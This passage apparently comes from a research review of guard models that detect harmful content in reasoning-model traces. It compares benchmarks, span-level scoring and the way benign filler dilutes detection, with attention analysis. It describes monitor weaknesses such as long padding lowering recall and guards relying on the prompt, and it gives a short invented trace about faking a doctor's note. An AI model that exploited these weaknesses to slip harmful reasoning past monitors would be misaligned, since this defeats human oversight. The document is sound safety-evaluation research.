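Each guard judged the prompt alone, the prompt with the trace, and the prompt with the answer. The average F1 across 18 guards was 75.75% on prompts, 66.31% on traces and 70.53% on answers. Fourteen of the guards did best on prompts and worst on traces. The table shows some of the guards, with the type of error that Wu and colleagues found most common.

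| Guard model | Prompts | Traces | Answers | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.27% | 84.26% | 86.11% | Roughly balanced |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 86.96% | 79.60% | 81.39% | Misses |
| NemotronGuard-8B | 85.99% | 77.74% | 80.78% | Misses |
| Llama Guard 2 | 70.45% | 63.67% | 63.40% | False alarms |
| WildGuard | 86.37% | 59.63% | 69.86% | Misses |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 60.47% | 59.02% | 57.88% | False alarms |
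| Llama Guard 4 | 66.52% | 50.73% | 62.92% | Misses |

The drop in score from answers to traces varies widely between guards. Llama Guard 4 lost 12 points and WildGuard lost 10, but none of the five guards that did best on traces lost much more than 3.

Many of these scores are poor even in absolute terms. Because 46% of the traces were unsafe, a guard that flagged every trace would have an F1 of about 63%. Six of the 18 scored below that, and two more were within a point of it.

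Guards with similar F1 scores can also fail in opposite ways. ShieldGemma-9B and WildGuard score almost the same on traces, but ShieldGemma flags a lot of safe text while WildGuard misses harmful text. YuFeng-XGuard-8B had the best balance, missing 13.65% of unsafe traces and flagging 15.77% of safe ones. Some of the differences may only reflect each guard's cut-off for writing "unsafe". A guard that misses too much might do better with a lower cut-off, but a test at a single setting can't show this.

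Even a high score doesn't prove that a guard detected the harm in the trace, because the guard is also given the prompt. If 57% of the prompts behind the 5,000 outputs are unsafe, as in the full prompt set, and every unsafe trace follows an unsafe prompt, a guard could reach an F1 of about 89% without using the trace at all. It would only have to label each prompt correctly and give the trace the same label. No guard in the test scored that high.

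Real guards also make mistakes on prompts. With PolyGuard-8B's error rates on prompts, the shortcut would score about 82% on traces, close to PolyGuard's actual 82.57%. This doesn't show that PolyGuard uses the shortcut, and WildGuard evidently doesn't, since it does well on prompts and badly on traces. Measuring false alarms only on safe traces that follow unsafe prompts would directly test whether a guard uses the shortcut.

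All 18 guards scored higher on traces from Chinese prompts than on traces from English prompts. The best guard scored 88.46% on the Chinese set and 82.82% on the English set. Its score varied less with the model that wrote the trace, from 84.93% on Qwen traces to 82.99% on Gemma traces.

Wu and colleagues did not test ReasoningShield. Its 91.8% and YuFeng-XGuard's 84.26% come from different traces and labels, so we can't tell from them which is the better detector.

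### Evidence for the verdict

Wu and colleagues also tested whether guards could identify the text that justified their verdicts. Only three of the guard families write explanations, so the test covered four models. It compared the words of each explanation with a reference quotation copied exactly from the trace:

overlap F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the explanation + words in the quotation)

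YuFeng-XGuard-8B had the best score on traces, at 14.88%. Octopus-14B scored 14.56%, the smaller YuFeng-XGuard 13.08% and gpt-oss-safeguard 12.58%. Wu and colleagues conclude that guards are poor at extracting accurate evidence.

A guard is likely to score low on this measure even when it has found the right passage. Suppose the reference is a 20-word quotation and the guard writes a 60-word explanation. If the explanation includes the whole quotation, it scores only 50%. An explanation that accurately paraphrases the passage and shares six words with the quotation scores 15%, about the same as the best guard. An explanation of the wrong passage could get the same score by sharing six common words such as "the" and "to".

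The results suggest that this mismatch matters. YuFeng-XGuard-8B's verdicts were more accurate on prompts than on traces, but its overlap score for evidence was lower on prompts, at 11.68%. The four guards' overlap scores on traces lie within 2.3 points of one another, while the F1 of their verdicts ranges from 76.55% to 84.26%. If overlap mainly measured the ability to find harmful text, it would probably follow verdict accuracy more closely.

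The average also includes safe traces, which make up 54% of the benchmark. A safe trace has no harmful passage, and any number of harmless sentences could support the verdict. Which sentences to quote can be debatable for unsafe traces too. In one example about psychological manipulation, the reference consists of sentences where the model plans its list of tactics. A guard that quoted the tactics themselves could score close to zero.

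Some of the failures are real, as when Octopus correctly labeled a trace unsafe without identifying the harmful content. But the overlap score doesn't measure how common such cases are, so a score of 14.88% is weak evidence that guards usually base their verdicts on the wrong text.

Li and colleagues used a more lenient test in which human reviewers checked whether a detector's analysis mentioned at least one element that supported the correct label. Of 120 potentially harmful or harmful traces, ReasoningShield's analysis did so for 89.2%, compared with 62.5% for Qwen2.5-32B and 54.2% for the Llama model from which ReasoningShield was built. On 80 safe traces, the reviewers found no case in which ReasoningShield labeled harmless content as harmful.

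That last result looks too good to be typical. ReasoningShield mislabels about 10% of safe traces in the main test, and at that rate it would make about eight mistakes among 80. The sample may have been unusually easy. Naming one harmful element is also much easier than finding all of them, so 89.2% is not the share of harmful text that the detector located. Asking guards to copy out the harmful sentences, and scoring only unsafe traces, would be fairer than either test.

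### Newer general models as judges

There is little direct evidence on how well frontier models judge whole traces. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, the best prompted judges in Li and colleagues' tests, both date from 2024. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) includes newer judges such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it examines whether safety judges adapt to context, not how often they find harm in a trace.

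Its test settings limit each judge to 512 output tokens and count a judgement in the wrong format as an error. Qwen2.5-72B used about 430 tokens on average in the efficiency test by Li and colleagues. A judge that writes a long analysis of a trace could run out of tokens before giving its verdict, and its score would then understate its ability to recognise harm.

*TRACE* offers indirect evidence that newer models can judge well, because three recent general models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, supplied most of its labels. When people relabelled 1,000 of the 5,000 outputs, Wu and colleagues found a kappa of 0.84 between the human labels and the benchmark's. If safe and unsafe labels were about equally common, that means about 92% agreement. The best guard agreed with the benchmark's labels on about 85% of traces.

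The two figures are not strictly comparable. The kappa is not broken out for traces, and people had already settled some of the labels. The kappa also measures a panel of three models, so any one of them might do worse alone. Comparing each model's original votes on traces with the human labels would show how well that model judges them.

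## Finding the exact sentences

If a detector only gives a verdict of "unsafe" on a trace of several thousand words, someone still has to find the two sentences that justify it. A reviewer who knows where those sentences are can check the verdict in seconds, and a developer can remove them before showing the trace to a user. Locating the passage is also a harder test than giving a verdict, because a detector can reach the right verdict by luck or from the user's question alone.

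### Ways to point to a passage

The most direct method is to split a trace into sentences and label each one, as Kakkar and colleagues do in HarmThoughts. Precision, recall and F1 are then calculated over sentences instead of whole traces. The method depends on splitting the trace correctly. In one of their example traces, the third of 26 "sentences" is a block of more than twenty sentences, so even a correct label on it would barely narrow down where the harm is.

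A detector can also identify a passage by its step number. *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for reasoning errors that splits a trace at its blank lines and looks for the first faulty step. The monitor scores a point for each faulty trace in which it identifies that step. It gets no points for naming an adjacent step or for finding a later fault.

Alternatively, the detector can quote the harmful words. A program can then search the trace for the quotation, so the detector and the reference don't have to divide the text in the same way. But the quotation has to be exact, so a detector that describes the harm in its own words can score badly even when it has found the right passage. This is the weakness of the evidence scores in TRACE.

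Content moderation researchers work at a finer level still and record the position of every character in the passage.

A detector's selection can be compared with the reference by exact match, which gives credit only if the two are identical, or by partial overlap, which gives credit for the part they share. The usual measure of partial overlap is the overlap F1 that TRACE uses for evidence, which can be computed over sentences, words or characters.

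### Scoring one short trace

Suppose a user asks for a fake doctor's note, and the model writes this trace before refusing:

1. The user wants a fake doctor's note for work.
2. That would be fraud, and they could lose their job.
3. They could copy the letterhead from a local clinic's website.
4. Adding a real doctor's name would make it look genuine.
5. But I shouldn't help anyone deceive their employer.
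6. I'll suggest asking for a day of unpaid leave.

The reference marks sentences 3 and 4 as harmful, 20 words in all. Detector A flags sentences 2 and 3. Detector B quotes 13 words, from "copy the letterhead" in sentence 3 to "a real doctor's name" in sentence 4.

| Score | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the whole trace | Correct | Correct |
| First harmful sentence | Wrong (2) | Correct (3) |
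| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Overlap F1, sentences | 50% | 100% |
| Overlap F1, words | 50% | 79% |

The sentence score for B counts a sentence as found if the quotation touches it. Counting characters instead of words would give B 80%.

Exact match is too strict here, since B found almost everything a reviewer would need. The overlap scores separate the two detectors, but they don't measure how much harm each mistake would do. A developer who deleted A's selection would remove a harmless warning and leave an instruction in the trace. A would still do well at stopping the model while it was writing, because its first flag comes just before the harm begins. A team that wants to remove harmful text should therefore look at recall separately, and a team that wants to interrupt the model should measure how early or late the first flag comes.

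### Toxic spans in online comments

*SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition to find the words that make an online comment toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. The comments came from the Civil Comments platform, and crowd workers had already judged about 30,000 of them toxic. The organisers asked new raters, up to seven per comment, to highlight the parts responsible. A character counted as toxic if most of a comment's raters had highlighted it, and each unbroken run of toxic characters formed a toxic span.

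The final dataset has 7,939 comments for training, 690 for trials and 2,000 for testing. The comments are much shorter than reasoning traces. A test comment averages 186 characters and a toxic span about 8.

The organisers calculated a character-level F1 for each comment, then averaged the scores. F1 doesn't work when the reference has no toxic characters, so on those comments they gave a detector 100% if it highlighted nothing and 0% if it highlighted anything.

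| System | Character F1 |
|---|---|
| Best team | 70.83% |
| Second team | 70.77% |
| Median submission | 67.58% |
| List of toxic words | 64.98% |
| Random choice for each character | 12.22% |

The best team combined three detectors built on BERT, a small language model. Two labelled each word as beginning a toxic span, inside one or outside one, and the third predicted where spans start and end. The team kept every character that at least two of the three detectors marked.

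All this gained less than six points over a word list, which flagged words that often appear inside toxic spans in the training data and seldom outside them. This is probably because most of the spans are single words, with "stupid" and "idiot" among the most common. Harmful passages in traces are seldom like this. For example, "They could copy the letterhead from a local clinic's website" in the invented trace has no word that a list could usefully flag. A high score on toxic spans is therefore weak evidence that a detector could find instructions written in ordinary language.

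The raters agreed only moderately about which characters were toxic. Their kappa was 0.61 on a first sample of 35 comments and stayed above 0.55 in larger ones. The best team lost 29 points, some of which may reflect these disagreements more than any failure of the detector.

Toxic comments with no single toxic phrase were the most difficult. Raters were instructed to highlight nothing and tick one box if a comment was not toxic, or a different box if the whole comment deserved highlighting. The majority rule can also leave a comment without a toxic span when each rater highlights different words. An empty reference can mean that the comment is not toxic, that all of it is toxic, or that the raters disagreed about which words were toxic. In all three cases, a detector that highlighted the entire comment would score 0.

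The test comments average 0.92 toxic spans each, so at least 8% must have none. One comment without any is a rant about a shooting that contains several obvious insults.

Traces can pose the same problem on a larger scale, because a plan may be harmful as a whole even though each of its sentences would be harmless elsewhere. A benchmark of traces should at least record "no harmful sentence" and "harmful throughout" as different answers.

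Some newer guard models give a verdict and the unsafe phrases together. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained one such model, LR-Guard, on prompts with marked phrases (*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*). They trained three versions on different datasets and tested each version on all three datasets. F1 for the phrases ranged from 62% to 78%. When the training and test prompts came from the same dataset, F1 was 10 to 18 points lower for the phrases than for the verdict, so finding the unsafe phrases was harder than deciding whether the text was unsafe, even in users' prompts.

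### Sixteen roles in HarmThoughts

Kakkar and colleagues extend sentence labelling to reasoning traces. HarmThoughts contains 1,018 traces, 785 previously labelled "harmful" and 233 "partially harmful". The traces came from OpenThinker-7B, QwQ-32B and two sizes of DeepSeek-R1. Claude's 16 labels fall into six groups, shown here with their shares of the 56,931 sentences.

| Group | What the sentence does | Share of sentences |
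|---|---|---|
| Disabling safety | Overrides a refusal; recasts the request as acceptable; adds an empty disclaimer | 2.9% |
| Enabling compliance | Assumes a benign motive; takes on a persona | 2.1% |
| Executing harm | Plans the task; supplies harmful knowledge; checks its accuracy; works around an obstacle | 60.5% |
| Concealing harm | Explains how to avoid detection | 3.5% |
| Preserving safety | Notes a risk; offers a safe alternative; cites a rule | 8.5% |
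| Neutral | Considers the user's intent; weighs the ethics; fills space | 22.6% |

The researchers then tested how well detectors could assign the labels. For three methods that read a model's internal activations, they also merged the 16 labels into broader groups and measured the scores again. These methods had a macro F1 of roughly 0.70 to 0.85 when distinguishing only harmful from safe, but between 0.25 and 0.50 on all 16 labels. Kakkar and colleagues conclude that benchmarks with coarse labels can overstate how well a monitor works.

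Part of the drop in score comes from how macro F1 is calculated. It gives every label equal weight, so the 296 sentences that override a refusal count as much as the 22,310 that supply harmful knowledge. A detector that gave every sentence the most common label would score about 0.41 with two labels, if neutral sentences count as safe, and about 0.04 with 16. A score of 0.50 on all 16 labels is therefore much further above that baseline than it looks. The best activation method, a simple probe, ranked the correct label first for 62% to 67% of sentences and among its top five for about 97%.

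These figures suggest that the probes often confuse similar roles, or do badly on rare ones, but still detect whether a sentence is harmful. The two-label score is the relevant one for only finding harmful sentences, while the 16-label score matters for understanding how a model's reasoning led it to help.

Detectors that read the text did somewhat better on the 16 labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given examples in its instructions, reached a macro F1 of 0.56, the best result for a model without special training, while GPT-4o reached 0.41. Llama models fine-tuned on HarmThoughts reached 0.64 with 3 billion parameters and 0.62 with 1 billion.

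The lead over Gemini is less certain than it looks. Part of the lead probably comes from training on Claude's labels. The models also seem to have been scored on different sentences. Kakkar and colleagues list 54,208 scored sentences for Gemini, nearly the whole dataset, but the fine-tuned models could be scored fairly only on sentences held out from training. Still, it is striking that such a small model came out ahead, and fine-tuning looks like a cheap way to teach a detector one set of labels.

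Some general models also failed to answer. When given examples, Gemini 2.0 Flash returned no usable label for 34% of the sentences, and its score of 0.53 covers only the rest. According to Kakkar and colleagues, such failures often happen because the model refuses to process harmful text. These refusals leave the sentences most likely to be harmful unlabeled, so a team should count refusals as misses or send those sentences to another detector.

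### Real cautions and empty disclaimers

Sentence 2 of the invented trace warns about fraud. This warning could be a real caution if the model then refuses, or an empty disclaimer if it writes the note anyway.

The detectors in HarmThoughts had less context than Claude, which was given the whole trace when it labelled each sentence. The activation methods used numbers that a model computes from left to right, so their input reflected the prompt and the earlier text but not the later text. Kakkar and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors treat each sentence independently and expect that using more of the trace would help. Some of the detectors' errors were therefore probably unavoidable, because their input lacked the evidence for the right label.

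However, the text after a warning affects its label less than one might expect. Almost every trace in HarmThoughts goes on to harmful execution, so most warnings would be labelled as empty disclaimers if later compliance were enough to earn that label. Claude labelled only 678 sentences as empty disclaimers and 2,919 as noting a risk.

The full definitions explain the difference. A sentence that only names a risk counts as noting a risk. A disclaimer counts as empty when the model has already decided to comply and adds the warning for show. That decision often appears earlier in the trace, where a detector running alongside the model could find it. In the invented trace, the model has not decided anything when it mentions fraud, so the sentence fits the definition of noting a risk, even though two harmful sentences follow.

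When the earlier text doesn't show whether a sentence is harmful, a detector can wait a few sentences before labeling it. This works for reviewing finished traces, but a monitor meant to interrupt the model would be waiting while the model wrote the harmful text.

### Harm without a warning sign

A monitor might also look for signs that a model is about to go wrong, such as overriding a refusal or assuming a benign motive. To check how often these signs appear, Kakkar and colleagues found the first sentence that executes harm in each trace and examined the five sentences before it. Twelve traces had no such sentence. In 70% of the others, the five sentences contained neither a safety concern nor any step that disabled safety or justified helping.

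The short window partly explains why most models seem to slip into harm without hesitation. Concerns and justifications make up only 13.5% of all sentences. If they were scattered at random, five sentences in a row would contain none of them about 49% of the time. Harm can also start before there are five sentences to examine. In one published trace, about a script for a phone scam, the first harmful sentence is the third of 47. Two random sentences would contain no concern or justification about 75% of the time. Finding one there is even less likely because the labelling rules treat nearly every opening sentence as neutral.

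A sentence counts as the start of harmful execution even if it only announces a plan for the harmful task and gives no usable instructions, so a monitor may have a little more time than the 70% figure implies.

Sentences that disabled safety or justified helping came shortly before the harm in about 25% of traces from the smaller DeepSeek-R1 model and 16% of those from OpenThinker-7B. These sentences could give a monitor extra evidence, but a monitor that relied on them alone would miss most of the harmful traces in this dataset, so it also has to recognise the harmful sentences themselves.

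### Dividing a trace by purpose

SafeRBench (Gao et al.) avoids some of these difficulties by using larger units and fewer labels. GPT-4o divides each trace wherever its purpose changes, so a list of six methods that serve the same purpose forms one chunk. Each chunk gets one of six labels, including "flags a violation", "direct harmful content" and "redirects to something safe". A flagged violation keeps its label whatever the model writes next, so there is no need to tell a caution from a disclaimer.

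To test this, three experts divided and labelled 200 traces, and their consensus served as the reference. Boundary F1 measures how well a method's dividing points match the experts'.

| Method | Boundary F1 | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.912 | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.885 | 82.1% |
| BERT, labelling a sequence | 0.456 | 31.4% |
| BERT, finding boundaries | 0.412 | 28.7% |

GPT-4o did much better here than at choosing among the 16 roles in HarmThoughts, where it labelled only 63% of sentences correctly. The traces and labels differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of any one change. But it suggests that general models can label the parts of a trace quite well when the categories are broad and don't require guessing why the model wrote a sentence. People also produced the reference labels here, which makes the result more convincing than agreement with another model would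 be.

The 89.4% is an average over all the labels, so it doesn't measure how much of the harm GPT-4o finds. If harmful chunks were uncommon, a method could reach 89.4% while missing a large share of them.

Small boundary errors can also distort the share of a trace's tokens that counts as harmful, especially when the harmful passage is short. If a 120-token trace contains one harmful chunk of 12 tokens, the share is 10%. If the detector mistakenly includes the 12-token sentence before that chunk, the share doubles to 20%. The same mistake on a 60-token chunk would raise the share only from 50% to 60%.

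### Locating reasoning errors

Researchers have also worked on finding mistakes in reasoning, where the results look much better. Wang and colleagues use a general language model with detailed instructions as a monitor. It reads each step as it appears, together with the problem and all earlier steps, and returns a verdict, an error type, a confidence score and an exact quotation of the faulty text. If it finds a fault, it can stop the model that is writing the steps.

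In the first version of the paper, the best monitor identified the first faulty step in 84.88% of traces. That test reportedly used 450 traces, but the sampling described in the paper, 50 from each of five sources, would give only 250. The latest version uses 600 traces and reports 92% for a monitor running on Gemini 3 Flash, 90.33% for one on the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and 89.67% for one on GPT-5.5. The best competing method, a model trained to score the steps of maths solutions, reached 74.33%.

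Some monitors depended heavily on their instructions. When Wang and colleagues removed the list of error types and the request to classify each error, Gemini's score dropped from 92% to 59.33%, while Qwen's barely changed. The Gemini monitor found 97% of reasoning loops, in which a model repeats itself, but only 77% of logical fallacies. Loops are easy to recognise, and many of those in the researchers' data came from attacks designed to trap the model, so the overall score may overstate how well the monitor detects errors.

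On correct solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the earliest error in a maths solution, Wang and colleagues' monitor wrongly flagged 2.07% and the model trained on maths steps flagged 3.63%. On correct reasoning from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Mistake, the figures were 5.75% and 41.09%. The maths-trained model's sharp rise in false alarms is a good reason not to assume that a detector of maths errors would work on harmful passages. DeltaBench tests a similar skill on the long traces of reasoning models, which is closer to the conditions a harm detector would face.

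Error detection and harm detection also use different criteria for flagging a sentence. A calculation is wrong because of the problem and the steps before it, and nothing the model writes later can make it right. Whether a sentence is harmful can depend on its purpose and on what a reader could do with it. Correct instructions for a harmful act can be more dangerous than mistaken ones. An error monitor would treat double-checking such instructions as good reasoning, but HarmThoughts counts the check itself as harmful.

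A detector needs to find every harmful passage in a trace, because a trace can contain several separate ones. This differs from checking for reasoning errors, where finding the first error is often enough because the steps that build on it are unreliable anyway.

Wang and colleagues also tell their monitor to ignore guesses and questions, since a model may need to try out an idea before rejecting it. The same rule would be a mistake in a harm detector, because a guess such as "Maybe they could copy the letterhead from a clinic's website" gives the reader the same idea as a firm statement. A model that corrects a calculation can still reach the right answer, but taking back an instruction doesn't help, because anyone who reads the trace can still see it.

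## How surrounding benign text lowers detection

A detector that flags a harmful passage in isolation can miss the same passage among thousands of harmless words. Researchers call this effect dilution. They measure it by placing a known harmful passage in harmless text, called filler, and checking how far recall drops as they add more filler. Adding filler lowers the harmful share, which is the fraction of words that belong to the harmful passage. A 100-word passage makes up 39% of a 256-word text but only 0.3% of a 32,768-word one.

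### Harmful samples in Wikipedia filler

*LongGuard*, published in August 2026, took short samples labelled safe or harmful from 17 safety benchmarks and surrounded each with Wikipedia passages. The resulting texts ran from 256 to 32,768 words. At each length, it tested 1,100 harmful samples twice, once with random passages and once with passages on a similar topic. About two-thirds of the harmful samples were users' prompts, and the rest were model responses, which are closer to reasoning traces.

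The test covered 15 configurations of 13 guard models, with two models run at both a strict and a lenient setting. Average recall fell from 73.1% at 256 words to 23.0% at 32,768 words. More than half of that drop came by 4,096 words, where recall averaged 43.8%, and many reasoning traces are that long.

The table shows eight of the configurations.

| Guard model | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 4,096 words | Recall, 32,768 words | False alarms, 256 words | False alarms, 32,768 words |
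|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 22.2% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 88.4% | 63.3% | 44.5% | 18.5% | 10.9% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 83.0% | 70.1% | 32.4% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 64.4% | 17.1% | 25.1% | 7.9% | 15.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 0.0% |
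| WildGuard | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 16.3% | 43.1% |

A guard's score on short text is a poor guide to how it will do on long text. WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard started within three points of each other, but at full length WildGuard flagged 2 of 2,200 harmful texts, while gpt-oss-safeguard flagged more than two-thirds. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, which had the best F1 on the traces in TRACE, lost 51 points.

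The average share of safe texts that guards passed barely changed with length. The paper reports a fall of 1.3 points, but the figures in its own table average to a rise of 1.3 points, from 86.7% to 88.0%. Individual configurations moved in opposite directions. Eleven raised fewer false alarms on long texts, but their recall also fell because they had become more likely to call any text safe. ShieldGemma was the extreme case, calling every text safe at 32,768 words.

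The other four configurations raised more false alarms, which the researchers attribute to unreadable output, meaning that the guard didn't give its verdict in the required format and a program couldn't interpret it. The researchers counted such output as wrong whatever the true label, so it appears as a miss on harmful text and a false alarm on safe text. At full length, 40% of WildGuard's outputs and 36% of NemotronGuard V3's were unreadable. This is the less dangerous way to fail because a team can notice it. However, it doesn't explain WildGuard's collapse, since WildGuard labeled almost every harmful text safe even among its readable outputs.

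Recall rose slightly for three guards at the longest lengths, although the paper describes the fall in recall as monotonic. NemotronGuard V2's recall rose from 17.1% at 4,096 words to 25.1% at 32,768. Recall for NemotronGuard V3 and Llama Guard 4 rose by less than three points each.

The false-alarm rates are probably lower than they would be on ordinary long text. The researchers screened the filler with several guards beforehand and removed any chunk that even one of them flagged, whereas real traces are not screened this way.

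### Separating dilution from length

Adding filler both lowers the harmful share of the text and lengthens it, so the results so far don't show which of the two lowers detection. A control experiment isolates the effect of length by filling the space with copies of the harmful sample instead of Wikipedia text. The text still grows to 32,768 words, but all of it is harmful.

| Text around the harmful sample | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 32,768 words | Loss |
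|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
| Copies of the harmful sample | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

(The averages for filler match the 13 configurations that remain without the two lenient settings, which is why they differ a little from the averages above.)

Recall fell almost three times as far with benign filler as with copies of the harmful text, so dilution is the main cause. Length also matters, because the guard missed a third of the texts made up entirely of harmful material. Some of the texts may have been too long for WildGuard's base model, which takes about 32,000 tokens, since 32,768 words come to roughly 44,000 tokens.

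The difference between the two rows is only a rough measure of the effect of dilution, because the amount of harmful material in the control grows along with the text. A 100-word sample appears more than 300 times at full length, so the guard has more than 300 chances to detect it. Length might lower detection by more than 18 points if the amount of harmful material stayed fixed.

The researchers also grouped the padded texts by how much of each text was harmful. When harmful content made up more than half the text, guards caught 73.7% of harmful prompts and 83.5% of harmful responses. When it made up less than 0.5%, they caught 31.7% and 33.6%. This fits the dilution account, but the smallest shares occur mostly in the longest texts, so this comparison also mixes the effects of dilution and length, and the control with copies is better evidence.

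### From attention to the verdict

*LongGuard* examines why harmless text makes a guard miss harmful text that it has already processed. In six of the guards, the paper traces the problem from attention to the score gap to the verdict.

An attention head draws on earlier tokens by giving each one a score, then converting the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

weight of a token = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

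The weights are positive and add up to 1, so tokens compete for a fixed total. Suppose a text has h harmful tokens and f filler tokens, and each harmful token scores a points higher than each filler token. Together, the harmful tokens receive

harmful weight = h × e^a / (h × e^a + f)

With an advantage of 2, each harmful token counts as much as 7.4 filler tokens. A passage of 100 harmful tokens gets about 83% of the weight when there are 156 filler tokens, but only about 2% when there are 32,000, even though the passage and its scores are the same in both cases.

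The advantage would have to rise from 2 to about 7.3 to keep 83% of the weight against 32,000 filler tokens. Each doubling of the filler adds 0.69, so the required advantage grows with the logarithm of the length, as *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows in general form. But *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that the scores of a model with a finite vocabulary are bounded, so every token's weight in a head that attends to the whole text must shrink towards zero as the text grows.

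The same spreading of attention can also keep models from finding the right document among many, according to *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026). One fix the paper tests multiplies the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of items. In the example above, a fix like this that left the short text unchanged would raise the advantage on the long text from 2 to 3.7 and the harmful weight from 2% to 12%, which is still far below 83%.

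Real guards' attention to harmful text falls less than the simple example suggests. The researchers measured how much weight the last token of the input, where the guard forms its verdict, gives to the harmful sample. Averaged over all heads and layers, this weight shrank by a factor of 3 to 5 between 256 and 32,768 words, compared with a factor of 37 in the example. Some heads must be much better than others at picking out the harmful text. In the control with copies, the weight on harmful text increased.

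Adding filler to harmful samples narrowed the average gap between the "unsafe" and "safe" scores in all six guards. In several guards, the gap fell below zero for much of the distribution, which changes the verdict to "safe". Adding copies of the harmful sample instead did not consistently narrow the gap.

The three measures are also correlated. Across 48 combinations of guard and length, after adjusting for length, attention correlated with the score gap at 0.65, and the score gap correlated with recall at 0.83. The correlation with recall is unsurprising, since the guard's verdict follows from the score gap. The correlation between attention and the score gap is more informative, but the 48 points come from only six guards, and a guard that gives harmful text more attention may differ from the others in many ways. The researchers describe the results as consistent with a causal link, not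 proof of one.

Attention to the harmful text is also concentrated in a few heads. In each guard, the 5% of heads that attend to it most account for 28% to 52% of the total attention it receives. Many of these heads have a similar function in the general models from which developers built the guards, so safety training seems to strengthen an existing ability to find information in a text. The guards' training appears to have strengthened this ability enough for short inputs but not for long ones.

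### Hiding the filler

Two experiments come closer to testing whether the filler causes the drop in detection. In the first, researchers took harmful texts of 8,192 words or more and blocked the guard's attention to the filler, leaving only the harmful sample and the instructions visible. Recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they instead hid the harmful sample and left an equal amount of filler visible, recall fell to 24.0%. The gain therefore depends on which text remains visible, not only on how much.

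The 24.0% is surprisingly high, because the visible filler had nothing harmful in it. Guards also receive the user's question when they judge a response, so a harmful question may have remained visible, or blocking attention may have disturbed the guards in some other way. Some of the correct verdicts probably did not come from reading the harmful sample. The 47.8% starting point is also odd, because the same six guards averaged about 40% at 16,384 words and 29% at 32,768 in the main test. The samples or the scoring must have differed. The direction of the result is convincing, but I would not rely on its exact size.

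The second experiment left the filler visible and multiplied the attention that the most selective 5% of heads gave to the harmful sample. Doubling it raised recall by 1.5 points, and multiplying it by eight raised recall by 6.4 points. The same change to randomly chosen heads did not help, which suggests that the selective heads affect the verdict. But the eightfold boost recovered far less recall than hiding the filler did, even though it should more than offset a loss of attention by a factor of 3 to 5. Information about the harmful text probably also reaches the verdict by other routes, such as through the tokens in between, and filler can dilute those routes too.

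### Toxic sentences in mixed lists

Dilution also appears when general models have to find harmful sentences instead of giving one verdict. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) mixed harmful and harmless sentences into numbered lists and asked a model to return the numbers of the harmful ones. They drew the sentences at random from three datasets of social media posts and Wikipedia comments, covering hate speech, offensive language and toxic language. The main lists ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens, harmful sentences made up 5% to 50% of each list, and each setting had 128 lists.

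As a baseline, the models also judged each sentence separately, and they flagged far too many. On the toxic language dataset, Llama 3 caught 98% of the toxic sentences, but only 28% of the sentences it flagged were toxic. When the models judged sentences in lists, recall was lower, but the number of sentences flagged was much closer to the true number of harmful ones. A model can match that number and still miss harmful sentences. For example, if it flags 10 sentences in a list with 10 harmful ones, but only 6 of its choices are correct, it has missed 4.

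To test dilution directly, Ghorbanpour and Fraser fixed the number of harmful sentences and added harmless ones, up to 200 sentences in all. Recall and precision both fell. The drop in precision is weak evidence of dilution by itself, because precision tends to fall whenever harmful sentences become rarer. The drop in recall is stronger evidence because recall doesn't have that tendency.

Recall and precision on harmful sentences kept rising as the harmful share of the content grew to 50%, the highest tested. Macro F1 levelled off or dipped after 25%, because at higher shares the models flagged sentences more readily and made more mistakes on the harmless ones. According to the paper's abstract, performance peaks when 25% of the content is harmful and declines when harm is very sparse or dominant. The results support only part of this, and the peak at 25% does not apply for a team that wants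 to find harm.

Implicit harm, which has no openly offensive wording, was harder to detect than explicit harm. When Qwen2.5 classified single sentences from the offensive language dataset, half of them harmful, it detected 87% of explicit harm but 59% of implicit harm. Implicit harm was also harder to detect in lists of sentences. This matters for traces because harmful instructions in them often use ordinary language.

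All three models, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, have 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier. Current frontier models are far more capable, and neither this study nor *LongGuard* tests one as a judge. Longer inputs also make the task harder in a way that has little to do with harm, because the model has to keep track of up to 200 numbered sentences. The study is good evidence that dilution also occurs with other kinds of models than guard models and other filler than Wikipedia text, but it provides little basis for estimating how much recall a current frontier model would lose.

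### A guard trained on long inputs

Most guards are trained on short texts, which may partly explain why they fail on long ones. In *AprielGuard*, Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter guard on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and tested it on 282 long documents, including incident reports and conversation threads. About half of the documents had harmful material inserted at varying depths. The insertions were meant to fit the surrounding text, which makes this test more realistic than one with random Wikipedia passages.

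AprielGuard caught 96% of the harmful documents with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If training on long inputs explains this result, dilution is much less of a fixed limit than the softmax argument might suggest. That argument implies that attention must eventually spread out, but it doesn't imply that this must happen within 32,000 tokens.

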